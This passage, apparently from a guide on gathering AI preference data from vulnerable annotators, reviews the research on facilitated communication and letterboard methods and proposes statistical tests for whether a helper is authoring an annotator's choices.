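Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted these effects, because reward models learn better from people who choose the way the model assumes. A project that wants to know what vulnerable annotators themselves prefer should try to avoid these effects. The experiments used a game with fixed scores, and nobody has repeated them with chatbot answers and people who need support. Still, small differences in the screen and the training changed people's choices even though the rules of the game stayed the same.

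Practice should therefore teach annotators how to choose without teaching them what makes an answer good. Choosing between two pictures of food or two songs works well for this. The supporter can correct an annotator who presses both buttons, but should never tell them that they picked the right answer. Screens should not show word counts, quality ratings or other people's choices. Every annotator should also hear the same explanation of what the data are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

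### Breaks and repeat sessions

Tired annotators are more likely to guess or agree. Hollomotz split most interviews into two parts of 30 to 60 minutes, usually a week apart, and stopped when people tired of talking. Hollomotz also transcribed the first part before holding the second, which showed where communication had gone wrong. *Adults with intellectual disabilities' satisfaction regarding their hospitalization*, a Swiss survey, also found that breaks made the questionnaire easier to complete. Having a caregiver present made it easier too, which is a reason to make the task easier before deciding that an annotator needs a helper.

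The length of the texts largely determines how many sessions an annotator needs. Reading a pair of 300-word answers aloud takes four minutes, so 15 comparisons and five reversed repeats take 80 minutes. With 60-word answers, they take 16 minutes. An annotator could do practice items and five comparisons in the first week, five more and two repeats in the second, and the last five and three repeats in the third.

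An annotator's first session may not be representative of later ones. The 2026 dementia study ran its standard assessment four times before trying an adapted version, partly to see whether signs of confusion would fade with experience. If an annotator's choices are inconsistent in the first week but consistent in the third, the project should repeat the first week's comparisons before bringing in a proxy.

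## What facilitated communication showed about who authors an answer

Some annotators cannot reliably press a button or point on their own, so a helper may steady their arm or keep a keyboard within reach. Researchers have tested one form of this help, facilitated communication (FC), many times. In FC, a facilitator typically supports the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard or board. In controlled tests, the messages came from the facilitators, who generally didn't know they were writing them. Supporters of FC believe that many people who don't speak have ordinary intelligence and language but can't control their movements well enough to show it.

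### From facilitated typing to letterboards

Rosemary Crossley pioneered facilitated communication in Australia, and Douglas Biklen introduced it to the United States, where it spread in the early 1990s. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, the speech-language pathologist Prizant (2026) recalls that he first encountered it in July 1991, when he was asked to join a panel at the Autism Society of America's annual conference.

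That year Biklen and colleagues described 22 people who typed with a facilitator. *Authorship in facilitated communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) recounts that parents and teachers doubted the typing because it was unexpectedly sophisticated and people would type only with certain partners. Biklen's group argued that the typing was genuine because it contained unusual misspellings and phrases, because people differed in how they moved and how much support they needed, and because some messages held information that the facilitator seemed not to know. Odd spellings could also come from two people moving one finger. Messages containing information unknown to the facilitator would be much better evidence, but nobody had controlled what the facilitators knew.

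In two later methods, the facilitator holds up a letterboard instead of holding the person's wrist, and gives spoken or gestured prompts while the person points. Supporters usually call the facilitator an assistant. Soma Mukhopadhyay, the mother of an autistic boy, brought the first method, the Rapid Prompting Method (RPM), to the United States in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (2026). Elizabeth Vosseller, a speech pathologist in Virginia, launched the very similar Spelling to Communicate (S2C).

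A facilitator who holds a wrist can push it towards a letter. One who holds a letterboard can instead tilt or shift it, prompt at a moment that hints at the letter, or take the board away once the word looks right. Evidence about pressure on the wrist therefore doesn't automatically apply to letterboards.

### Testing who wrote the messages

In an authorship test, or message-passing test, researchers give the user and the facilitator different information and check whose information appears in the message. Wheeler and colleagues did this in 1993 with a T-shaped screen, which let them show each person a picture that the other couldn't see. The pairs typed the name of the user's picture only when the facilitator saw the same picture.

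One objection to such studies was that the researchers might have picked the wrong users. Saloviita and colleagues therefore tested all the regular FC users at the only two schools known to use the method routinely in a Finnish city. The 11 children, aged 7 to 15, had intellectual disabilities, and five were diagnosed with autism. They had used FC for one to three years and typically typed full sentences. Based on what the children had typed, school staff believed six of them had normal or even superior intelligence.

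The researchers tried to keep the sessions ordinary. The school's speech therapist ran them, usually in her own room, and the schools chose the facilitators they thought most successful. Instead of using screens, the therapist held the pictures where the facilitator couldn't see them or asked the facilitator to close their eyes. She also accepted rough spellings and similar words.

| Task | What the facilitator saw | Correct answers |
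|---|---|---|
| Name an object | The same object | 88% |
| Name an object | Nothing | 2% |
| Name a picture | Different pictures | 0% |
| Describe a picture | One loosely related word | 0% |
| Copy a written word or phrase | The same words | 64% |
| Copy a written word or phrase | Different words | 3% |

Overall, the pairs got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitator knew the answer. When the facilitator didn't know the answer or couldn't see the keyboard, they got three of 190 fully or partly right. Those 190 items include the children's attempts to type their own names while the facilitator's eyes were closed, all of which failed.

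The wrong answers reveal even more than the scores. In the copying task where the facilitator and child were given different words, the facilitator's words appeared in 35 of 72 answers and the child's in two. In another task, the children saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". One pair typed that a girl was asleep in bed at night, and no pair mentioned a rabbit. During the name-writing task, the therapist turned the keyboard face down while the facilitators' eyes were closed. Two children turned it back over, but the other seven who took part kept tapping the blank side.

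Two of the children could write single words alone, and both did worse with a facilitator. One girl, shown a teddy bear eating honey, typed the Finnish for "Teddyeats honey" with all ten fingers. With a facilitator's help she typed "ollo illoillo oppi", which means nothing.

The study has weaknesses. Facilitators could have peeked, although that would have raised the number of correct answers. The schools also didn't follow all the advice of FC's proponents, who say that users must look at the keyboard and that facilitators should keep reducing their support. None of the children looked steadily at the keys while typing with a facilitator. More careful practice might have given better results, but Saloviita and colleagues point out that studies favourable to FC have rarely documented where users looked or whether support was reduced either.

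Other experiments had similar results, with a few unresolved cases. *Controlled Studies*, a summary published by critics of facilitated communication, lists a 1995 test of 22 people in which at most two of 192 responses could have come from the users. In another 1995 study, two of eight people seemed to convey some messages, but the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations.

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review led by the communication researcher Ralf Schlosser, considered only experimental evidence on authorship and concluded that facilitators write the messages. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), searched for newer work and found 18 papers, of which 15 were commentaries and three were qualitative studies that assumed the users were the authors. The second review adds no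 test results, but it establishes that supporters had not published a successful test in the meantime.

### False accusations of abuse

Some facilitated messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. In a case that Calculator and Hatch examined in 1995, the accusation came through two facilitators. The father had to leave home and couldn't see his son for six months. When the researchers tested the son, his typed answers were all correct when the facilitator knew what he had been asked about, but his accuracy fell sharply when the facilitator didn't. They concluded that he didn't have the communication skills to make the accusation.

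Siegel tested two more young people that year, after authorities had removed them from their homes because of typed allegations. With independent facilitators, their answers were essentially random, although the facilitators believed both were typing as well as expected. Prosecutors dropped the charges. KFF Health News reports that there were numerous false accusations, some against fathers or others who doubted the method.

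An unreliable method also fails people who really have been abused, because nobody can safely act on what they appear to type. A project that collects preference data could run into this problem, for example if an annotator appears to type that a care worker hits him. Staff should report this as they would any other concern and tell the investigators exactly how the message was produced, including who was holding what.

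A typed "yes" to taking part needs similar caution, because a facilitator who may have written the answers may also have written the consent.

### How a facilitator can write without knowing it

The usual explanation is ideomotor movement, small movements that people make without intending or noticing them. This is also the standard explanation for the sliding pointer on a Ouija board. Saloviita and colleagues cite evidence that facilitators are typically sincere, and surprised to learn that they wrote the messages.

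Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) showed how easily this happens, using university students in place of trained facilitators. In their first experiment, 64 students heard easy questions and impossible ones and were told to answer both at random. Their answers to the easy questions were still right more often than chance, and they were only partly aware of this. In the second experiment, neither money nor pressure to answer quickly made a significant difference.

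The third experiment resembled FC more closely. Students tried to read the muscle movements of a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and never heard the questions. The students still got far more of the easy questions right than the hard ones. They gave the partner considerable credit for the answers, and those who believed in FC gave more. In a fourth experiment, a favourable video about FC made students more likely to say that it worked, and an unfavourable one made them less likely to.

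In the last experiment, some students touched the partner while others only imagined how the partner would answer. Both groups gave correct answers that could only have come from the students, but the group that touched the partner gave more of them. An honest proxy also imagines how someone would answer but knows that the answer is a guess, whereas a facilitator may feel that it comes from the other person's hand.

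In Kezuka's 1997 experiments, sensors on one pair showed the facilitator applying force around the correct key. Adults without disabilities also learned to follow such cues, so responding to them isn't evidence of intelligence. Kezuka also connected pairs with either a rod, which can transmit a push, or a ribbon, which can't. People could follow the rod without any visual cue, but accurate answers depended on pressure, which the ribbon couldn't transmit.

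A 1998 study replaced the facilitator with a mechanical hand support. All six autistic participants did better than chance with the human facilitator, but none could type with the device. If they had needed only physical support, some of them should have been able to type with it.

Users who cooperate with their facilitator can look more capable. One boy in the Finnish study never resisted his facilitator and typed quickly in faultless sentences. A psychologist had credited him with superior intelligence and a photographic memory, but his descriptions of pictures followed the facilitator's cue words. Four of the other children sometimes pulled away, spat or kicked. A project should treat such resistance as a refusal, regardless of what is typed.

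Most of these experiments involved spelling, but an annotator usually chooses between two answers, which makes it easier for a helper to steer them unconsciously. If all 26 letters are equally likely, picking one takes about 4.7 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 26), while picking A or B takes one bit. A helper could need up to nine separate cues to steer someone through "sunflower", but only one, such as a slight lean of the wrist, to steer them to A.

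### Whether the tests are fair

Supporters of FC have argued that controlled tests are unnatural and make people anxious, and that some users have trouble finding a specific word on demand. The Finnish researchers designed their study to address these objections. The children knew the therapist and the room, and they did no better on a task where any reasonable description of a picture would have counted.

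Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia whose child uses S2C, objects that a seemingly simple test may demand a skill nobody has taught nonspeaking children. Speaking children spend years learning to tell adults things the adults don't already know. Nonspeaking children miss that practice, and their letterboard lessons mostly concern things the assistant knows.

Anxiety or lack of practice might explain why a child didn't type "rabbit", but neither explains how the child could type a word from a card that only the facilitator had seen. For anxiety to explain the results, the children would also have to become anxious whenever the facilitator's eyes were closed and calm down when they opened. A failed test doesn't show what the user might learn to do later, but a message containing information that only the facilitator had is strong evidence that the facilitator wrote it.

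Some advocates object to testing in principle. Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old nonspeaking autistic woman who types on a keyboard that her mother holds, told KFF Health News that calls for such tests show a lack of respect for disabled people. People may understandably resent having to prove that they wrote their own words. But testing also checks the facilitator's influence, and users whose facilitators are overriding them have the most to gain from it.

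### Eye-tracking and letterboards

Supporters of letterboards most often cite *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). The participants were nine autistic people aged 14 to 26 whom a letterboard centre considered skilled, with an average of three years' practice. The same assistant read each of them a text about either the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, and asked 24 questions. Some had a single answer, and others were as open as "What's something you've had to wait on?" She held the board upright but didn't touch the participants, who wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

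The participants pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of their letters were correct for the word they were spelling. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second before. Individual rates ranged from 32% to 99%. They looked at the board for more than 90% of their spelling time, and six never looked at the assistant while spelling.

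Jaswal and colleagues argue that cueing can't explain this. The assistant would have to signal one of 26 letters each time, and the participant would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act. That should be slow and produce many mistakes, yet every participant managed at least one run of more than 20 correct letters. Participants also paused before new words and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, as fluent typists do.

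Critics replied in 2021 with *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication*. A recurring complaint, made there and in *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, is that Jaswal uses elaborate equipment and statistics to get indirect evidence when a direct test would be simpler.

The complaint is reasonable because the assistant had read the text and asked the questions herself. She knew the answers to the factual questions, and nobody could check the answers to the open ones. A participant who can spell also wouldn't need a cue for every letter. After S, U, N and F, "sunflower" is the obvious guess, so cues for the first few letters could be enough. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant sometimes said a word aloud before the participant had finished it. The pauses between words and the faster spelling of common letter pairs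 show that someone was spelling fluently, but both could also appear if the participant was spelling a word that the assistant had suggested. The coders tracked fingers and eyes but did not track movements of the board.

Even so, a sceptic has more to explain here than in the Finnish study, where children tapped on the back of a keyboard. The eye movements make it unlikely that these nine people were blindly touching whatever letter came under their finger. The results are decent evidence that they could find letters and spell with a board in front of them, but much weaker evidence about who chose what to say.

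A later study by Jaswal's group looked at spelling more directly. More than half of 31 nonspeaking people responded faster to letters when they had clues about which ones to expect, according to IFLScience's *Surprising claims for literacy skills among nonspeaking autistic people*. This suggests they knew something about spelling. But they had used letterboards for over five years on average, so the result may not apply to nonspeaking people in general. Knowing how to spell also doesn't establish who wrote a particular sentence.

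### The search for a test of the newer methods

*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) looked for experiments on letterboard methods that could show who was writing. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, the review found 5,856 published records mentioning the methods but no adequate test of authorship. An earlier review, *Rapid Prompting Method and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019), also found none. Schlosser and colleagues recommend that people not start or continue using the methods until controlled trials show that they work.

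Emily Willingham criticized the review in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026). The reviewers wrote before starting that they expected to find few studies or none, and their criteria ruled out eye-tracking and analyses of language. They rejected nearly all the records based on their abstracts and read only 25 in full. Jaswal compared this approach to asking whether six-month-olds know that hidden objects still exist but accepting only recent studies in which babies reach for them. Such a review could find nothing even though decades of research using other methods had answered the question.

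The comparison would be fair if the excluded methods could settle who wrote the messages, but eye-tracking alone can't do that when the assistant knows the answers. Willingham is right, though, that finding no eligible studies is different from finding that the method failed a test. The review shows only that nobody has published good evidence either way since RPM reached the United States in 2001, not that S2C users' messages come from their facilitators.

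*Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, a reply from the critics' side, argues that the lack of studies should count for more here than it usually would. FC is a closely related method that failed its tests, and mistaking a facilitator's words for a disabled person's can do serious harm. These are good reasons to demand a test before relying on the messages, but weaker reasons to assume that the letterboard methods would fail it, since they remove the physical contact that strongly influenced the messages in FC.

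Researchers carried out at least one test, which the *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* was due to publish in 2018 until the mother who had acted as her son's facilitator withdrew her consent, saying the paper had compromised her identity. According to the abstract, which is still on a preprint server, the researchers found no evidence of authentic communication. Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller have both declined to have their methods tested this way.

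Both sides have a stake in the debate. Jaswal has a child who uses S2C and has worked with an organisation that promotes it. Two of the reviewers appear as expert witnesses in court cases about FC, and one of them also develops communication devices that may compete with letterboards.

### Independent typists and a possible subgroup

In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) accept that an assistant can influence what a learner types. But they argue that other researchers have over-interpreted this to mean that influence always occurs and that nobody taught this way ever learns to type alone. They want research to focus instead on how successful learners became independent and whom the methods suit. "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind," they write, and they think it is too early for a randomised trial.

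Researchers dispute whether such learners exist. When other researchers responded, the same team replied with *Independent typers exist* (2026). Jaswal told KFF Health News that a handful of the couple of hundred spellers he has met can type independently. In *ASHA 2025*, a co-author of the empty review disputes two well-known examples. She says that Jordyn Zimmerman never used any form of FC, and that she herself has never seen a video of Danny Whitty typing an answer alone to a question he hadn't rehearsed.

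A video of that kind would settle a particular case, since a person who answers new questions with nobody holding the board or prompting is plainly the author. But it wouldn't show that the assisted lessons gave the person that ability. One boy in the Finnish study began to read and write a little after about a year of FC, and the researchers couldn't tell whether FC had helped. To find out, they would have had to compare him with similar people who had learned some other way.

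David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the January commentary, thinks that some autistic people may benefit, particularly those who go on to spell independently, and that researchers should use several methods to identify them. Unlike Jaswal and colleagues, he considers message passing a very reasonable method, provided that enough people take part to show whom the techniques do and don't work for.

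Amaral attended a conference of adults who used letterboards and keyboards, and had the impression that there was little or no manipulation. He rightly calls this anecdotal, because even facilitators can't reliably tell when they are steering. His proposal to test each user is still the most useful one available, because it would identify any who are writing their own messages, even if group averages hide them.

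### The dispute in 2026

Political support for assisted spelling grew faster than the evidence for it. In January 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several advocates of the methods to the federal Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, including two nonspeaking people, one of whom was Bonker. At its first public session in April, the 20-member panel passed a resolution, partly in her words, that calls "robust" communication programmes essential for autistic people. According to KFF Health News, the resolution also asks the health department to pay for training in assisted spelling for those who want it.

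Professional bodies disagree with the panel. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association has opposed RPM and S2C since 2018, and the National Autism Center issued a similar statement in June 2026. Researchers and advocates who distrusted Kennedy's panel had set up a rival committee in March. One of its members, Amy Lutz, has an autistic son and opposes spending any public money on spelling. She argues that spelling turns people like her son into puppets and keeps them from evidence-based education.

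People who use the methods describe the opposite experience. In *Why Wouldn't You Try It?* (2026), an essay for the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, Gregory Tino describes being unable to communicate for 24 years, and frustration that turned into aggression, before S2C "saved my life in every sense of the word". Tino became fluent with three partners in about a year and has self-published six books. If Tino wrote the essay, it is important testimony, and dismissing it silences someone who has already waited 24 years to communicate. But the essay can't establish who wrote it, because a facilitator who sincerely believed in the method could have produced a similar text. Typing with three partners is some evidence that the words don't come from one partner's private ideas, but all three could share the same expectations.

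The argument reached a much wider public through *Upward Bound*, a novel published under the name of Woody Brown, an autistic man who spells on a letterboard with his mother's help. It became a New York Times bestseller. On the *Today* show on April 1, his mother spoke complete sentences that she said were his, but as far as viewers could see, the letters he touched didn't match them and often looked like gibberish. Critics also noted that she had worked as a script analyst in Hollywood. The Browns did not respond to KFF Health News. The television clip shows that a letterboard message depends on the person reading it out as well as the person pointing, though it can't establish who wrote the novel. A camera on the board would let others check the letters.

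Another popular production, the podcast *The Telepathy Tapes*, presented autistic spellers as telepathic because they spelled out things that only their facilitators had been shown. This setup unintentionally resembled an authorship test, in which the same result would count as evidence that the facilitator was the source.

### Preferences, typing and authorship

Much of the anger in this dispute comes from conflating three claims that are supported by different evidence: that a nonspeaking person has preferences, that they can learn to type alone, and that a particular assisted message is theirs.

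People can show preferences without spelling. Noah Simmons, a 17-year-old speller whom KFF Health News met at a climbing centre, scrambled nearly to the top of a wall, slid down and high-fived his instructor. He evidently enjoys climbing, whether or not he wrote "Im going to crush it again!" on the letterboard his mother was holding. His mother acknowledges that whoever holds the board could be steering. In a 1996 case study, a person with developmental delays conveyed no messages through facilitated communication but was 100% accurate when exchanging picture cards, and preferred the cards.

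Being able to type alone doesn't make every assisted message genuine either. The Finnish girl could write about a teddy bear and honey on her own, but her facilitated message was still nonsense. An annotator who types short words independently at home may still be following a facilitator's hand during a long session. Finding that a facilitated message came from the facilitator is also little evidence about whether the user could learn to write or had something else to say.

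A project collecting preference data needs to know who made each choice, and removing the facilitator may avoid the question. Eight of the ten Finnish children who tried could point to all ten pictures on request without help, although only two could do the same with letters. Their schools had been guiding their hands through full sentences all day. An annotator like them could probably choose between two voices or pictures without help, and a developer would learn more from that choice than from a fluent paragraph that the facilitator may have written.

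If an annotator can respond only while a facilitator touches them or holds the board, the project should record the answer's author as unknown until that pair has passed an authorship test. A pass applies only to that facilitator and the kind of answer tested, so a pass on short words doesn't cover opinions about tenancy advice. Bonker told KFF Health News that in certain settings she can type without her mother holding the keyboard, but not in interviews with strangers. A project could let her choose the room and the people, and ask her to answer there with nobody else touching the keyboard.

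## Testing whether a helper is authoring the answers

The simplest check on a recorded choice is to read it back to the annotator and ask if it is right, but people often fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers compare pairs of chatbot responses and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. The workers did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and some justified the wrong response in detail. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

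The page showed only one response, with no A or B label, so workers would probably catch more errors if they saw both responses side by side. But these workers were fluent in English and had no helper present whom they might want to please. An annotator who depends on the helper has more reason to go along with a mistake. Wu also cites experiments with photographs of faces in which accepting a swapped choice influenced people's later choices, so reading back a wrong answer could change the preference it was meant to check.

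An authorship test avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on what anyone says about the choice.

### When to require a test

A test of whether the helper is authoring the answers is needed when an annotator can respond only with a facilitator, or when only one person claims to understand the annotator's responses. An example of the second case is a man whose sister says that his upward glance means the first answer. No test is needed when a supporter reads both answers aloud and then moves out of sight.

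The project should run the test before the first real comparison and before relying on any consent given through the helper. Hemsley and colleagues argue that researchers have a duty to establish authorship before assuming that such consent is informed and free. The project therefore needs another way to get consent for the test itself. It can follow the local rules for people who can't consent, and stop if the annotator resists. In the Finnish study of facilitated communication, parents gave written consent after the researchers told them that the method's validity was disputed.

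The helper needs to consent too, knowing what failing the test would mean and who would hear about it. Small studies make it hard to keep results private. The Transmitter reports that the mother who withdrew from a letterboard study had told people she was taking part. The researchers had planned to recruit several participants but ended up with a case study, so the people she had told could have identified her.

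### Setting up a fair test

*Whose Voice Is It?* (Elleseff, 2026) recommends using an evaluator with no stake in the result and filming the annotator, the device and the helper. The evaluator should define what counts as success, failure, prompting, correction and non-response before the first trial. Elleseff is a speech-language pathologist, and the guide appears on a website that campaigns against facilitated communication, but these safeguards would equally protect someone whose answers are their own.

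Elleseff also treats a provider's refusal to allow testing as a serious warning sign. Refusal is much weaker evidence than a failed test, because the annotator and helper may be tired of being doubted or may distrust the evaluator. If they refuse, the project should record the author of the answers as unknown and offer another way to respond.

#### Setting and practice

The annotator should have their usual helper, room and equipment. Saloviita and colleagues kept sessions to 20 or 30 minutes, spread them over several visits and stopped when a child or facilitator seemed uncomfortable. After a pilot with seven children, they cut the number of items because the tests were tiring both the children and the facilitators.

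The pilot also shows why personal questions make poor test items. All the children who typed got their mother's name right, but only one got their father's. The researchers hadn't checked which names the facilitators knew, so the correct answers could have come from the facilitators. In the main study, the only correct answer about an object that the facilitator couldn't see was "pocketknife". A pocketknife had already appeared in two earlier rounds, and the same pair had just typed "pocketknife" when the object was a ball. *Some clarifications about message passing research*, a post on the same website as Elleseff's guide, sensibly requires that the helper not have seen the questions beforehand and have no way of knowing the answers.

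Practice can help annotators who aren't used to telling people things the listener doesn't already know. *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?* suggests letting the helper know the answers during practice. Once the pair can answer those items, they can try a few where only the annotator knows the answer. The project team should decide beforehand when practice ends, and count every trial after that point.

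#### Keeping the helper from knowing

A helper who is asked to close their eyes, as in the Finnish study, could still glimpse something by accident. Researchers who study babies have a similar problem, because the baby usually sits on a parent's lap. *What Do Young Infants Do During Eye-Tracking Experiments?* reports that about 45% of parents talked to their baby during the session and 25% pointed at the screen. In *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, parents kept silent and wore opaque glasses.

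Glasses would also work for an authorship test, provided the helper takes them off before the annotator responds. A helper who can't see the buttons can't give the usual support, so a failure would be hard to interpret. If the test uses sound, the annotator should wear headphones.

An evaluator who knows the answer can also give it away. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, the experimenter covered part of their own screen with a folder so they wouldn't know which version the baby was watching. In an authorship test, software can choose the picture and show it only to the annotator.

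### Starting with right answers

The first test uses pictures, so that each trial has a right answer:

1. The software chooses one of two pictures at random, such as a dog or a cup, and shows it to the annotator while the helper wears opaque glasses.
2. The picture disappears. The helper takes off the glasses and supports the annotator in the usual way.
3. Both pictures appear on buttons, with their sides chosen at random, and the evaluator asks "Which one did you see?"
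4. The software records the first button pressed. Nobody comments on the answer.
5. The pair completes 12 trials, with new pictures each time.

If the annotator's information never gets through, each trial has a 50% chance of being right. Twelve trials can produce 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 66 have exactly ten right, 12 have eleven and one has all twelve:

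chance of 10 or more correct = (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 1.9%

A score of ten or more is therefore good evidence that the annotator's information is getting through. A lower score is less informative, because an annotator who forgets some pictures or sometimes presses the wrong button can easily miss the pass mark. A second session of 12 trials on another day, with a combined pass mark of 18 out of 24, makes the test fairer to such people and slightly harder to pass by luck:

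| How often the annotator's answer is right | Chance of 10 or more out of 12 | Chance of 18 or more out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 56% | 81% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% |

The project must choose one of these rules before it starts. If a pair could retake the 12-trial test until they passed, someone who guesses would have about a 6% chance of passing within three attempts. Testing on a second day also helps rule out a bad morning as the reason for a failure. Saloviita and colleagues repeated picture tasks with two children, one a week later with a new facilitator and the other three weeks later with the same facilitator as before. The answers changed, but all were still wrong.

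A second scorer should check some of the videos without knowing what the helper saw. In the Finnish study, an outside scorer did this for 26% of the responses and agreed with the researchers on 99% of those. Button presses need less interpretation than typed words, but the scorer can still check for prompts, corrections and presses that the annotator seemed to resist.

#### Telling steering from guessing

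A low score doesn't show whether the helper is steering or the annotator is guessing. To find out, the project can add trials in which the helper sees a picture too, sometimes the same one as the annotator and sometimes the other one. The evaluator tells both people that their pictures may differ, but not when. These invented results show the number of correct answers out of 12 for each kind of trial:

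| Annotator | Helper saw the same picture | Helper saw nothing | Helper saw the other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Kim | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Lena | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Jonas is reporting what he saw. Kim's answers follow the helper, since 11 of the 12 in the last column named the helper's picture. Lena's answers follow neither her own picture nor the helper's, so she may not understand the task, or the buttons may not suit her. If the project had tested only with an uninformed helper, Kim and Lena would have had the same score.

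#### Asking questions without the helper

Some annotators may find spoken questions easier than questions on a screen. In *Matter of Luz P.* (1993), a New York appeals court considered an 11-year-old girl who had apparently accused her parents of abuse through facilitated communication. The lower court had required expert evidence that the method was scientifically accepted. Sullivan, writing for the appeals court, held that a practical test was enough. The judge could ask Luz questions while the facilitator was out of the room, then bring the facilitator in to help her answer.

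A project can test whether the helper is authoring the answers by asking about something the annotator has just seen and the helper hasn't. For example, the evaluator could ask "What was in the box?" if the helper has never seen the box. "What did you have for lunch?" is a poor question if the helper knows the menu, because the helper could supply the answer. One or two correct yes-or-no answers could be lucky guesses, so the evaluator still needs a pass mark based on chance.

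### Why a pass doesn't settle preferences

A helper who hasn't seen the picture has no answer to steer towards, but in a real comparison the helper usually sees both answers and may prefer one. Jonas did well even when his helper had seen the other picture, which is reassuring, but he knew what he had seen. He might be much easier to sway when he can't decide which of two answers he prefers.

Preferences also have no right answer to check against, so Jonas can't be wrong when he chooses the short answer about the refund. If his helper likes it too, she may have steered him, or they may simply agree.

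### A test for preferences

The next design distinguishes steering from agreement by changing where the helper's favourite appears. It is an illustration, so a project should try it on a small scale before relying on it.

Working alone, the helper first records which output they prefer in each of 40 pairs. The evaluator replaces any pair without a clear favourite. On another day, the annotator and the helper sit at separate screens that show the same pair in each trial. The outputs appear in the same order on both screens in 20 randomly chosen trials and in opposite orders in the other 20. The evaluator tells both people that the screens may differ. The annotator reads the outputs or hears them through headphones, then presses the left or right button with the helper's usual support. The software records the output on that side of the annotator's screen.

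Suppose the short answer about the refund is on the left of the annotator's screen, and the helper prefers it. If that answer is also on the left of the helper's screen, a helper who steers the annotator towards it will push the annotator's hand left, and the software will record the short answer. If it is on the right of the helper's screen, the helper will push right, and the software will record the long answer. An annotator who chooses without the helper's influence will pick the same answer in either case.

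| Result | Matches with the helper's preference, same order | Matches, opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 17 of 20 (85%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| No sign of steering | 12 of 20 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

In the first row, the recorded choice depends heavily on the order shown on the helper's screen. If that order made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than once in 10,000 tests.

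The gap also gives a rough estimate of how often the helper steers. Let *s* be the share of trials in which the helper determines the choice, and *m* the share of the remaining trials in which the annotator happens to agree with the helper:

matches in the same order = s + (1 − s) × m

matches in the opposite order = (1 − s) × m

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *s*, so the helper in the first row steered about 65% of the trials. In the other 35%, the annotator agreed with the helper about 57% of the time (20% / 35%). The calculation assumes that the helper steers equally often in both orders and always towards the output they said they preferred.

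In the second row the gap is only five percentage points, which chance could easily produce. But an annotator who pressed buttons at random would match the helper about ten times in each order, which looks much the same. So would an annotator who always pressed the left button, as long as the helper's favourite was equally often on either side. The project therefore needs both tests:

| Picture test | Preference test | Most likely explanation |
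|---|---|---|
| Pass | No sign of steering | The annotator is probably making the choices |
| Pass | Steering | The annotator can answer this way, but the helper interferes when they have a favourite |
| Fail | No sign of steering | The choices may be random, or the task may be too hard |
| Fail | Steering | The choices largely reflect the helper's preferences |

Even after two good results, an annotator who can tell a dog from a cup may be guessing when they compare long texts. Repeating some comparisons with the texts in reverse order, as in any other session, would help reveal this.

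### What the tests can miss

A helper who can see the annotator's screen can steer towards the same output in both orders. The result might be 17 matches out of 20 each time, which looks like shared taste. The screens should therefore face away from each other, and the outputs should have similar lengths so that timing doesn't reveal the order. A reviewer should check the video for remarks such as "the left one's about pharmacists".

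Influence from before the session doesn't show up either. If a mother tells her son on the way there that sensible people like short answers, he may choose short answers on his own screen without further help. He authored those choices, but she still affected them. A high match rate in both orders is a reason to ask what they discussed beforehand, and perhaps to repeat some comparisons with a helper who has different tastes.

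Forty trials can also miss a good deal of steering. In the example with 12 and 11 matches, the margin of error on the gap is about 31 percentage points either way, so the helper could be steering more than a third of the comparisons. If the project decides in advance to treat a gap of seven or more matches as steering, it would wrongly flag a helper with no influence at most about 2% of the time. If the annotator otherwise agrees with the helper half the time, this rule would have about a 90% chance of catching a helper who steers half of the comparisons, but less than a 50% chance of catching one who steers 30% of them.

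With 100 trials in each order, the margin of error falls to about 14 points. Few vulnerable annotators could manage 200 test comparisons, but a supporter who works with 20 people could do ten with each. The combined result would measure the supporter's usual influence, though it might not reveal heavy steering of one person.

A helper may also steer only on certain topics. Suppose four of the 20 trials in each order are about complaints against carers. The helper steers all of these and no others, and the annotator agrees with the helper on half of the rest. There will be 12 matches in the same order and eight in the opposite order, a gap too small to fail the test. If a project plans to collect preferences about complaints, most of its test items should be about complaints.

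Finally, helpers may take more care when they know they are being tested. The project can reduce this problem by telling everyone at the start that some opposite-order trials will occur, then scattering them through ordinary sessions. This also lets the project detect changes in helpers' habits over time. The workers in Wu's study learned about the swapped responses only afterwards, when they received a written explanation and could withdraw their data. Such deception is harder to justify with annotators who depend on the helper, but the explanation and the chance to withdraw are worth copying.

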